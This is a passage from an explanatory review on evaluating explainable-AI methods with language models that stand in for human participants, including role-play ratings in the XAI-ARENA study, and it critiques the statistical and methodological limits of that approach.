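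A positive correlation with the human order in 12 of 14 models is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three of the six possible orders of three displays correlate positively with the human order, so a model that guessed would succeed half the time. Models from the same company may also share mistakes, so they may provide fewer than 14 independent tests. The intervals cover only variation in the models' answers, not uncertainty in the human order, although Kenny and colleagues note that some differences between the displays were small in the original study.

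A language model may also have information that participants lacked. The formula for blood alcohol is well known and probably in the training data, so the researchers gave the inputs names such as "x1" and invented new relationships between them. This stops the model from reproducing a memorised formula, but it also removes the everyday knowledge about drinking that people brought to the original task. The model is then closer to a complete novice than the participants were, and a result found with users who have such knowledge may not hold for users who lack it.

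Asking a language model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but Kenny and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model has reproduced the differences between people. Suppose half of a population are novices who score 60% with explanation B and half are experts who score 85%. The average is 72.5%, and the difference between the groups gives the scores a standard deviation of 12.5 points. A model's answers could have the same average and spread just because its output is partly random, without any of them resembling a novice's or an expert's. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such models in addition to user testing, not as a replacement.

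#### Asking a model to play a role

A researcher can instead tell the model what kind of person to imitate. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. The model rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and usefulness for action, which produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

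To compare the model's ratings with people's, the researchers recruited 48 participants online. Each rated six explanations from a single case, a prediction about whether a telecoms customer would leave. Their ratings correlated fairly strongly with the model's (0.69). But this shows only that the ratings agreed for one case, and a model that reproduced people's ratings perfectly would also reproduce their overconfidence.

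The researchers also compared the model's faithfulness ratings with technical tests. The ratings had almost no relation to the results of an erasure test, which deletes the highest-ranked inputs (correlation −0.13). They were closely related to stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly (0.75 on one measure). However, a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a letter that blamed every refusal on a short credit history would be perfectly stable, whatever the real reasons were. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also point out that the correlation with stability may arise partly because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

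GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings may be based entirely on what people generally write about these methods, and not on the explanations, because the prompt named the explanation method and the type of model it explained. Explanations of logistic regression, which textbooks describe as easy to interpret, got the highest ratings for faithfulness and transparency. GPT-5.4 could have produced this result by assessing the explanations well or by repeating common descriptions. Running the same explanations with the names removed or swapped would help to separate the two possibilities.

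The imitated role accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity and 60% for clarity, but only 7% for faithfulness and 4% for transparency. This split resembles the distinction between interpretability and faithfulness. The imitated end user generally gave the lowest ratings. But the prompt described the end user as someone with no technical background who wanted a clear and simple explanation, so the lower ratings for simplicity may just reflect that instruction.

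Role can have a large effect on ratings without changing which explanation is preferred. If the imitated end user rated every explanation two points lower than the imitated developer did, role would explain much of the variation, yet both would choose the same explanation. A good overall correlation with human ratings also does not show that the differences between roles are realistic. To show that, real developers, data scientists, managers and end users would have to rank the same explanations, and each imitated role would have to agree better with its own group than with the other three. Forty-eight participants would be too few, since even an equal split would leave only 12 in each role.
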